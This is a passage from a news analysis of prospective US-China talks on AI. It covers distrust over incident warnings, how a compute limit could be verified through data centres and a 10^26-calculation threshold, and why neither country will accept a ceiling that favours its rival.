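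#### Distrust

Each government suspects the other of causing the kind of incident the channel is meant to handle. Bessent said in November that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Warning the other side also reveals what one's own agencies can detect. Sharing test methods is similarly risky, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid is also a guide to building one that can.

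The two leaders have so far protected their talks from the worst of this. In November the New York Times reported that American security services suspected a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless", and Huang later told Congress that he did not believe it. Trump said he had not raised the matter with Xi. But in early December, City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reported a new quarrel over an American advisory on the risks of doing business in China. Officials may need the channel for decades, and personal goodwill between two leaders is a weak basis for it.

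#### Verification

A slowdown would need much more verification than a channel, which needs little because each side volunteers what it wants to share. Inspectors could start with large data centres, which are easier to find than software because they use so much electricity and so many chips. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so inspectors would need access to other countries. Any limit on computing power would become looser over time, because better algorithms would let companies train the same model with fewer chips.

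The two countries at least have a possible unit of measurement, the number of calculations used to train a model. China's draft export rules of October 2026 single out models trained with 10²⁶ calculations or more. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked, used the same number to decide which models companies had to report. But a threshold in a domestic rule relies on what companies tell their own government, and neither country has offered to let the other check.

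#### Catching up

A limit at the current frontier would keep the United States ahead, so a Chinese government that wants to catch up has little reason to accept one. A ceiling somewhat above what Chinese companies have reached could suit it better. China's largest models are still well below 10²⁶ calculations, so a ceiling there would leave its companies room to grow and would probably bind American companies first. Washington would refuse because that ceiling would help its rival, which is also why Beijing refuses to stop now.

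The two countries can more easily agree on measures that don't affect which of them leads in AI, such as warning each other about accidents, sharing some information on testing, and trying to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that anything like an arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump felt able to approve the talks because he was confident of the American lead. If Chinese models catch up, Beijing will have less to lose from a limit, but Trump may no longer feel secure enough to talk.
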